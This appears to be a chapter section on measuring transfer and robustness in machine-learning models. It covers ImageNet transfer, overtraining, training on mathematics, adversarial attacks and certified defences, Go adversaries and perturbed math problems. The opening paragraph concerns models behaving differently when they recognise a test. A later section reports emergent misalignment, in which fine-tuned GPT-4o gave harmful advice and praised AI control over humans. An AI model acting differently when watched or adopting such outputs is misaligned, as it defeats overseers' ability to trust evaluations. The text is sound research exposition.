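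Developers should test agents in situations where pursuing the intended goal leads to different behaviour from pursuing other goals that training rewarded equally, as when the coin was moved. If a model might behave differently when it recognizes a test, developers can compare test results with records of real use, collected with suitable privacy protection, and check whether the model can tell tests from real use. If it can, a low rate of bad behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

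## Transfer to other tasks

Transfer differs from performance under distribution shift because the task itself changes. To measure it, researchers compare results on the new task, called the target, with and without the earlier training. They can report either of two figures:

- Gain in accuracy: A_with(n) − A_without(n)
- Saving in data: N_without(a) / N_with(a)

A(n) is the accuracy on the target task after training on n target examples, and N(a) is the number of target examples needed to reach accuracy a. The subscripts show whether the model had the earlier training. In the cow-and-camel problem, the hump follower's earlier training cut the number of labelled photographs needed for the hump task from an average of three to one, but did not raise the final accuracy.

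Transfer is negative if the earlier training lowers accuracy on the target task or increases the data needed to learn it. For example, a learner restricted to the background follower's feature never exceeds 50% accuracy on the hump task. Catastrophic forgetting is the reverse problem, in which training on a new task worsens performance on an old one.

### Three ways to reuse a model

Developers can use a trained network on the target task without further training. They can also freeze its parameters and train only a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the network's final features and compares it with a threshold. Or they can fine-tune the whole network by training all its parameters further on examples from the target task. The choice of method can change which of two models looks better.

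Suppose a travel magazine wants photographs that show both a hump and a sandy background. It searches the new photographer's pictures, which are split equally among the four combinations of hump and background. Model A, the hump follower, has only the hump in its final features. Model B has both hump and background in its final features, and it answers "camel" if it detects either a hump or sand. When the magazine uses either model directly, it treats "camel" as "yes".

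| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 75% | 50% |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 75% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning with ample data | 100% | 100% |

Without further training, A is wrong only about humps on grass, while B is wrong whenever exactly one of the two features is present. A linear classifier trained on B's features can require both, but one trained on A's features cannot, because they contain no information about the background. Fine-tuning removes this difference because A's earlier layers can learn to detect sand again.

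None of A's scores is evidence of transfer. Answering "no" every time would also score 75%, because only a quarter of the photographs qualify, and a network trained from scratch with ample data would also reach 100%. B's features could still greatly reduce the data needed. A learner that already has both features needs about eight labelled photographs, on average, to see all four combinations, whereas a new network must first learn what humps and sand look like. With real models, a high score on a second task can also come from an easy task, plentiful target data or contamination, and only a baseline can distinguish these from transfer.

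### ImageNet models on other image tasks

In the 2010s, developers often started from a network trained on ImageNet and assumed that a better ImageNet score meant a better starting point. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested this assumption with 16 network designs on 12 other image collections, including ones of food, flowers and aircraft. It compared frozen features and full fine-tuning with a baseline of training each design from scratch.

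ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with average accuracy on the other datasets, at 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning. This correlation could arise without transfer, because a better design may learn any image task better. Among networks trained from scratch, the correlation was 0.55 overall and 0.86 on the larger datasets. Fine-tuned networks beat networks trained from scratch in 189 of 192 comparisons, which is direct evidence of transfer.

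ImageNet training sometimes improved accuracy very little. On 100 types of aircraft, the best network scored 89.0% with ImageNet training and 88.8% without it, a difference of about 7 of the 3,333 test images. On car models, the scores were 93.3% and 92.7%. ImageNet has few labels for particular cars or aircraft, so training on it may not have encouraged the fine distinctions these tasks need. But it did save time. Across the collections, fine-tuning took an average of 1,151 steps to come close to its best result, while training from scratch took 19,531. ImageNet training also helped more when target data were scarce, though on aircraft this advantage was gone by 1,600 examples.

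The link between ImageNet accuracy and transfer also depended on regularization, meaning techniques that limit overfitting. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available networks instead of training their own, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training settings that differed between the networks. One was label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label. The settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but their effect on transfer from frozen features was about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 designs. The settings made little difference after full fine-tuning.

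### Catastrophic overtraining

Language model developers often train small models on far more text than the usual guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter, because the loss keeps falling. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) examined whether the extra text also gives a better starting point for fine-tuning. They used checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens.

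As a base model, OLMo-1B kept improving up to 3 trillion training tokens. The researchers fine-tuned its checkpoints to follow instructions using Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three runs. After this tuning, the 3-trillion-token model did about 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token model on AlpacaEval, in which a larger model compares answers with reference answers, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

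Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The baseline is an earlier checkpoint, so the result shows negative transfer from the last 0.7 trillion tokens, not from pretraining as a whole. The effect also depended on the task. When they trained the checkpoints to handle images, later ones did better on visual tasks but lost more of their ability with text.

They attribute the decline to progressive sensitivity, meaning that a parameter change of a given size does more damage after longer pretraining. To test this, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, added random Gaussian noise to the parameters, and measured perplexity on web text, where lower is better. Longer pretraining lowered the perplexity of the undisturbed models but increased the damage from noise. With enough noise, the perplexity of the disturbed models therefore fell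 at first and then rose as pretraining continued. More noise made the rise begin earlier.

A simplified linear network shows how the U arises. The network is the product of two d × d matrices and learns features in order of strength. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But noise in one matrix is multiplied by the entries of the other, which grow as the network learns. With noise of variance γ², the feature therefore adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, and learning it does more harm than good if σ is below 2dγ². Suppose that 2dγ² is 0.5 and that the features have strengths 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2. Leaving out a constant, the losses are:

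| Features learned | Loss without noise | Added by noise | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.20 | 0.00 | 5.20 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.70 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The base model improves with every feature, but the disturbed model is best after two features. If the noise had half the variance, the disturbed model would be best after three.

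Fine-tuning changes parameters less randomly than noise does, but it produced the same pattern in the small models when the learning rate was fixed. A lower learning rate reduced the damage, though the models sometimes learned the new task less well. When the learning rate was tuned for the new task, perplexity on web text eventually rose with longer pretraining for four of the six tasks shown, and perplexity on the new task rose for two.

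The evidence for catastrophic overtraining has two important limits. First, Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the effect might appear later or might not occur at that size. Second, the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints had lower learning rates as well as more training tokens. The researchers removed this confound only in their small models, where they trained a separate model for each token budget and lowered its learning rate to zero.

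### Tokens or learning-rate decay

Later work suggests that the confound matters. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) also found that later checkpoints forget more when fine-tuned at high learning rates, but they attribute this mainly to learning rate decay during pretraining. Their explanation involves sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current parameters. In simple gradient training with learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles that ceiling, and the same fine-tuning step does more damage in a sharper region.

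Two of the models that Rofin and colleagues studied, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, were trained at a constant learning rate until a final decay phase. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply during the decay. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped when the decay began. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Decay may also not be the whole explanation, because the small models of Springer and colleagues all ended at a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive with more tokens. However, the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of decay from that of more tokens.

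Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with and without learning-rate decay, then tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, their 8-billion-parameter model without decay scored 0.8 points below the best model with decay. Afterwards, it scored 1.1 points above the best such model. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the difference went from 1.5 points below to 0.7 above. These gaps are small, but the reversal appeared in several set-ups, which is good evidence that decay can improve a base model while making it a worse starting point for fine-tuning. The study compared learning-rate schedules, not token budgets, so it does not show that models without decay can train on unlimited text without harm.

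Other results agree only partly with the original finding. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also used Anthropic-HH for fine-tuning. Loss on new conversations from that dataset kept falling with longer pretraining, while loss on a different set of chats levelled off or rose slightly. Late checkpoints produced about equally good chat models, with win rates near 50% against the final one. The evidence that longer pretraining can increase forgetting is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes models worse at following instructions. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that mixing pretraining text into later training significantly reduces forgetting.

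### Training on mathematics

Developers who train language models on mathematics often hope that the skill will carry over to other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open models trained for reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) transferred better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate written solutions. But the models also differed in size, data and design, so the researchers ran an experiment with a single base model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

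All the training problems were math problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions with or without long reasoning, and the researchers kept those with correct final answers. For RL, the model wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for correct answers. The table shows average scores over four benchmarks in each group. "Other reasoning" includes science, programming and planning, and "non-reasoning" includes answering questions in conversation and following instructions.

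| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, no long reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

RL and SFT both raised the average on other reasoning tasks. (The paper gives the RL average as 60.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.) On non-reasoning tasks, the RL model gained 7.5 points, while the SFT models lost 24.6 and 16.7 points, a clear case of negative transfer.

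A few benchmarks account for much of the positive transfer. On the planning test, the base model scored 10.7 and all three trained models scored between 65 and 70. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RL model's score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, and this increase makes up more than half of its total gain on non-reasoning tasks. As in the random-reward experiments, part of the gain may come from format rather than reasoning.

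Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index that divides a model's average relative gain on the target tasks by its average relative gain on mathematics. A positive index means positive transfer, but a lower index does not always mean a lower score on the target tasks. On non-reasoning tasks, the index is −41% for SFT with long reasoning and −250% for SFT without it, although the second model kept the higher average score. Its index is lower because its gain in mathematics, the divisor, was small.

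The experiment also doesn't isolate RL as the cause. The SFT models learned from another model's solutions, whereas the RL model learned from its own, so both the training method and the source of the solutions differed. Training a model by SFT on its own correct solutions would help separate the two. The learning rate may also matter, since in Rofin and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned at lower rates to the same training loss forgot less.

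Huan and colleagues suggest that RL preserves more of the base model's internal structure than SFT does. By their measure, internal activity on mathematics shifted by 8.5 units after RL and 19.2 after SFT with long reasoning. But on non-reasoning tasks the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the scores differed by 32 points. This measure therefore doesn't explain the largest difference in performance.

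### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also transfer unwanted behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or praise for AI control over humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original GPT-4o gave almost none. "Emergent" here means unexpected and does not refer to model size.

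In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code also did not produce it when the user in the examples had asked for the code for a computer security class. The two sets of insecure examples differed in the request, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered.

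The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 20% for GPT-4o, because the models, training data and tests differ.

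Researchers disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that the training strengthens internal features linked to malicious characters, which the model had learned from pretraining text. On this account, the model could already produce the bad behaviour, and fine-tuning made it more likely. A less specific explanation is that fine-tuning shifts the model's internal activity in the same general direction for every question, and that this shift doesn't correspond to a coherent character.

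*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence compatible with both. The model's activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, so the uneven spread of misalignment partly reflects the starting model. The changes in activity on training and test questions also overlapped moderately or strongly. The researchers tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the training data equally well with less broad misalignment, but found no strong example. One may still exist, and the overlap in activity does not show that the shared change causes the bad answers.

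In the Llama experiment, the researchers took a direction in the aligned model's activity that corresponds to honesty and pushed the misaligned model's activity along it. Two versions of this intervention raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original 56.3%, but lowered the misaligned rate only to 24.2% and 20.8%. The direction evidently still affects honesty after the fine-tuning. But about half of the misaligned answers remained even when honesty was above its original level, so a loss of honesty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

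### Evidence for a claim of transfer

Developers who claim transfer should name the earlier training, the target task and the method of adaptation, and compare the model with a baseline that lacks the earlier training. Both models should have the same design, target data and tuning effort. Developers should compare them at several amounts of target data, because pretraining may help greatly with 100 examples and hardly at all with 10,000. If the difference is only a point or two, they need results from several runs.

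For a large language model, training from scratch on the target task alone is rarely a useful baseline. An earlier checkpoint can replace it, but the comparison then measures only the effect of training between the two checkpoints. If the checkpoints also differ in learning rate, developers need separate runs to distinguish the effect of the extra data from that of the schedule. To attribute a gain to a particular subject, such as mathematics, they need a control model trained for equally long on other material in the same format. Developers should report raw scores for each benchmark alongside any average or index.

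To detect unwanted transfer, researchers need to test the model outside the area of the fine-tuning, both before and after it. They also need a control dataset that resembles the training data but lacks the suspected cause. Even if the tests turn up no bad answers, the model may still give them at a low rate. If a model gives no misaligned answers to 300 independent, randomly chosen questions, the true rate for questions of that kind could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

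## Robustness to a stated set of changes

Claims about distribution shift and transfer usually concern a model's average results on other data or another task. A robustness claim has to hold for every change in a stated set, including the worst one. Freiesleben and Grote define it by four parts:

- The target is the property that should stay stable, such as accuracy.
- The modifier is the thing that changes, such as the background of a photograph.
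- The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that the claim covers.
- The tolerance is the largest movement in the target that still counts as stable.

With T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance, the target is robust if

distance(T, T after do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

"T after do(M = m)" is the value of the target after someone sets the modifier to m. Setting the modifier is different from selecting cases where it already equals m. In the original cow-and-camel photographs, 95% of the pictures taken on sand show camels, so comparing a model's results on sand and grass mostly compares its results on camels and cows. Replacing the background of each picture while keeping the animal avoids this problem.

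"The background follower is robust" is neither true nor false until all four parts are stated. The model's accuracy always equals the share of images whose background fits the animal, which is 95% in training. The table shows how the verdict depends on each part.

| Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of backgrounds that fit the animal | 90–100% | 5 points | Yes |
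| Accuracy | Share of backgrounds that fit the animal | 90–100% | 2 points | No |
| Accuracy | Share of backgrounds that fit the animal | 50–100% | 5 points | No |
| Accuracy | Share of humps that fit the animal | 0–100% | 5 points | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Share of backgrounds that fit the animal | 50–100% | 5 points | Yes |

Stability is not always desirable. In the last row, the model's confidence stays at 95% even if its accuracy falls to 50%. Freiesleben and Grote give the real example of saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network. Some of these maps barely change when the network changes.

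A model's accuracy can also be robust to a change when its individual answers are not. If rewording a set of 100 questions makes a model fail 10 it used to get right and pass 10 it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same even though 20 results have changed.

### Stability without accuracy

Freiesleben and Grote call in-distribution generalization a necessary condition for robustness, but their definition allows robustness without generalization if the target is the model's answers. For example, a classifier that answers "cow" to every photograph is right only half the time, but no alteration of an image can change its answer. They partly anticipate this case, since they call robustness "trivially given" when the modifier has no effect on the target. The example doesn't refute their more cautious claim that robustness isn't worth analysing in a model that generalizes badly.

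A stricter target removes the problem. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a classifier robust at an input if its answer is the same for all inputs within a given distance, and astute if that answer is also correct. Robust accuracy is the probability that the classifier is astute:

robust accuracy = P(f(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ε of x)

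The unchanged input is one of the x′, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. A model that meets this target must therefore, by definition, generalize to some degree.

But the more accurate of two models can still be the less robust. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a model's error under attack into natural error and boundary error. Natural error covers the cases that the model gets wrong without any change, and boundary error covers those that it gets right until somebody makes a permitted change. If an adversary may choose the backgrounds, the errors are:

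| Model | Natural error | Boundary error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background follower | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Hump follower | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Constant classifier | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Both the hump follower and the constant classifier would meet a limit on the drop in accuracy. Developers who want a useful model therefore need to state a minimum accuracy as well as a tolerance.

### Unlikely changes and unfamiliar inputs

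Freiesleben and Grote also distinguish robustness from uncertainty, which weights each possible situation by its probability. Suppose a hospital's model is 95% accurate on 99 scanners and 40% accurate on the hundredth. If each scanner handles 1% of the scans, the expected accuracy is about 94.5%, but the claim that accuracy stays within 5 points of 95% on every scanner is false.

The distinction holds, although probability still affects the choice of domain. People decide whether to include the bad scanner partly by considering how likely anyone is to use it. Past frequencies are a poor guide against an attacker, who can choose the bad scanner every time.

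Robustness is also distinct from extrapolation. The background follower fails after the change of photographer, even though that shift creates no new combination of hump and background. The constant classifier still outputs "cow" for a camel in the snow, so its output is robust, but it hasn't extrapolated anything useful. Robustness and extrapolation overlap when the target is accuracy and the domain includes inputs beyond the training range.

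### Average loss and worst-case loss

Accuracy after a distribution shift is an average over one specified distribution, and so is effective robustness. The worst-case loss replaces each case by the most harmful permitted version of it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compare two quantities, which in the notation of the risk are:

- Ordinary risk: E[ℓ(f(x), y)]
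- Adversarial risk: E[max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)]

Δ is the set of permitted changes. Because the maximum is inside the average, the adversary can choose a different change for each case. Averaging before choosing the worst change gives a milder test. Suppose a language model has a 90% chance of answering each of five wordings of a question correctly, independently of the others. Its expected accuracy on each wording is 90%, but it answers all five correctly for only 59% of questions.

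Adversarial training tries to lower the worst-case loss on the n training cases:

min over θ of (1/n) · Σ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. At each step, the training program searches for the change to each case that most increases its loss. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed cases.

In image experiments, researchers usually limit changes by size. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value, and an ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 93.8% of unchanged CIFAR-10 photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% under an attack that could change each value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels. An adversarially trained network scored 83.5% on unchanged photographs and 43.5% under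 the attack.

Neither limit covers every change that leaves the correct answer the same. Tsipras and colleagues give rotations as an example and say that the right set of changes depends on the application.

### What attacks and certificates establish

Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so researchers have to bound the robust accuracy from one side or the other. An attack is a search for a harmful change. If it finds one, the model isn't robust on that case, but if it fails, a better search might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change alters the answer. The model may also be robust on cases that the proof method can't certify. On a given test set, therefore,

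certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 images. An attack changes 300 of those answers to wrong ones, and a proof method certifies 450 of the right answers. The robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%. By the same reasoning, the 43.5% for the adversarially trained network is only an upper bound.

Many claimed defences failed once other researchers tested them with attacks tailored to them. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a small example of the limits of such tests. It reports that adversarial training of a network that decodes errors in quantum computers cut an attacking agent's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. The researchers then trained a new agent against the hardened network, and it found a different weak point, so the 16.2% measured resistance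 only to the first agent and not to every attack of the same kind.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a robustness guarantee for a smoothed classifier g, which can be built from any classifier f, however large. Given an image, g returns the class that f is most likely to assign when random Gaussian noise is added to the image.

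Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most likely class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer of g then stays the same for any change with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326, so

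R = 0.25 · (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 could turn one value from black to white or alter 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels each.

The proof uses the classifier that is easiest to fool among those that return class A for 99% of the noisy copies. With two classes, this classifier divides the inputs by a flat boundary at right angles to the adversary's change. Moving the image by a distance s lowers its probability of returning A to Φ(2.326 − s/σ). With σ = 0.5, the probability is still 63% at s = 1 and reaches 50% at s = 1.16. Any other classifier that starts at 99% has at least as high a probability of returning A after the same change, so the answer of g cannot change at any smaller distance. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

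In practice, p_A must be estimated by sampling. If f returns A for all 300 noisy copies, p_A is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, and the certificate holds with the same confidence. The certificate applies to g, not f, and covers only changes within the stated ℓ2 radius. It also doesn't show that the answer is correct, since a constant classifier has p_A = 1 and therefore an infinite certified radius. For this reason, certified accuracy counts only answers that are both certified and correct.

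More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifiers for each radius gave these approximate results:

| Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, and 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

Robust accuracy for the classifier in the first row is between 49% and 67%, and an attack could lower the upper figure.

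### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

In the smoothing results, ordinary accuracy falls as the certified radius grows. Tsipras and colleagues argue that such a conflict between accuracy and robustness can be a property of the data that more training examples would not remove. Their example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is tiny.

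With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it lies on the correct side of zero 99.9% of the time. An adversary who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that uses only this average is right 0.1% of the time. The same shift is too small to flip the strong feature, whose two values are 2 apart, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without the adversary.

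No classifier can be both highly accurate on ordinary data and highly robust to the adversary's shift. In ordinary data, the strong feature disagrees with the label in 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases, because it makes an error each time it does. After the shift, the strong and weak features indicate opposite labels in the same way in 95% of cases, but the strong feature is now correct. The classifier still follows it in at most a fifth of them, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. More generally, an ordinary error rate of e limits robust accuracy to 19e, which is 76% for a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy.

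Yang and colleagues reply that the theorem does not apply to typical image data. The theorem requires overlapping classes and an adversary strong enough to make the weak features look like those of the other class. They found that the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images with different labels was 0.212, while attacks usually change pixel values by at most 0.031. If the whole distribution had such gaps, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class would be both accurate and robust, because changing an image by less than half the gap would always leave it closer to its own class than to any other.

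These measurements are good evidence that accuracy and robustness to small changes don't have to conflict for such images, though they come from samples and exclude a few mislabelled or duplicate images in some datasets. They don't show how to find the robust classifier. The "nearest class" rule uses every image that could belong to a class, while training provides only some of them, and this can matter. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any dataset size, there are families of distributions in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

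Tsipras and colleagues accepted that classifiers that are both accurate and robust might exist for real data, but argued that current models might still depend on fragile features and lose accuracy when robust training removes those features. Yang and colleagues also blame training methods and offer some evidence that better ones help. On photographs of house numbers, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to a robust training method. Ordinary accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%.

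In practice, robust models still tend to be less accurate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers published up to 2024 with ordinary ones of the same or a similar network design. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on unchanged images, depending on the dataset and the permitted changes. About half of the matches were only approximate, but with exact matches the gap was still 4.0 to 14.0 points. Two robust models were about 0.4 points more accurate than their matched baselines. The networks also differed in training data and settings, so the gap can't be attributed to robust training alone. Taken together, the evidence suggests that models can in principle be robust to small image changes without losing accuracy, but that known methods usually reduce it.

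### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

In the board game Go, average strength and robustness need not conflict, because perfect play would be both strong on average and impossible to exploit. KataGo, a leading open-source program, plays far better than any human against ordinary opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97% of games against it when it ran at superhuman settings.

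*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily defeat the adversaries at Go. The adversaries beat KataGo by luring it into a serious blunder, typically one that lets them capture a ring-shaped group of its stones. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help. KataGo's high win rate against strong players therefore did not guarantee that it would beat a weak but specialized opponent.

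Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. In the first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, a small share of the program's practice games started from positions based on the attack. The repaired program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training against the repaired program, using only 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, the adversary won 92% of games. A different adversary, using a new attack that did not involve a ring, won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, well above the 64 that the researchers consider enough for superhuman play.

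The second repair alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. More search made the program harder to beat, though the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Ring attacks beat that program too, so the convolutional design is not the cause.

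These adversaries could query the program's network without limit, and training them still took a lot of computing power in absolute terms. The results show that resistance to every attack seen so far did not generalize even to close variants of those attacks. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes KataGo as state of the art among open-source programs and mentions these exploits, but does not test whether KataGo's latest version is vulnerable to them.

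### Changed names, numbers and wording

For language models, a natural set of changes alters a problem without changing the reasoning it requires. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models.

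Changing names had less effect than changing numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions of the problems than on the originals, although the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. The researchers point out that contamination could explain a drop.

One model's scores varied by more than 12 points between its best and worst test sets, and another's by about 15. A model that solved each problem independently with 80% probability would typically show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 such sets. So the spread shows that a model can solve one version of a problem and fail another, but not that it is less stable than an 80% success rate would suggest.

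The researchers also added relevant clauses, such as an extra discount on a phone call, and accuracy fell as the problems grew longer. This tests difficulty rather than robustness, because the added steps change the correct answer.

Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem is a better test of robustness. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause did not generally restore their accuracy.

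Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning formally. The failures are clear evidence that irrelevant details affected the answers, but weaker evidence that the models weren't reasoning formally. School problems rarely include useless numbers, so a model could have learned to use every number and still reason correctly about the rest of the problem.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer studies don't repeat the test. *INDUCTION* (2026) includes a small trial in which models had to find logical formulas before and after a consistent renaming of all symbols. Accuracy went from 66.7% to 73.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 40.0% to 33.3% for Gemini 3. Each difference is two problems out of 30, so the trial can rule out a collapse in accuracy but not a moderate effect.

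*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to logic problems across equivalent presentations. The older Qwen2.5-32B was more consistent than the newer Qwen3.5-27B for every family of relations tested, so newer models aren't always more robust. Even so, Qwen2.5-32B's consistency across presentations was 12.9 points lower than its consistency when it answered the same question again. Repeated answers are a useful baseline because a model's output can vary by chance even when the question stays the same.

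*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested seven open models on whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a set of logical conditions, with each problem in six wordings. Models could get deceptively high accuracy by answering "yes" too often, and a model that always answers "yes" is, like the constant classifier, perfectly consistent across wordings. The researchers therefore required a model that answered "yes" to supply an assignment, which a program then checked.

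### Evidence for a claim of robustness

Developers should state the target, modifier, domain, tolerance and minimum accuracy before testing. They should report both accuracy on unchanged cases and robust accuracy, and compare them with those of an ordinarily trained model of the same design. A model that always gives the same answer is a useful second baseline, because it scores well on tests that reward only stability.

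If somebody may search for a change that makes a model fail, evaluators need to search for one too, because random tests can miss rare failures. If one permitted rewording in 10,000 makes a model fail, 300 random tries have only a 3% chance of finding it, while 30,000 tries have a 95% chance. Evaluators need to attack the finished system with full knowledge of its defences, and report how much computing power and access they had. If the attack fails, developers can claim resistance to attacks of that kind and effort. To claim resistance to every permitted change, they need a proof, or a test of every change if the set is small enough.

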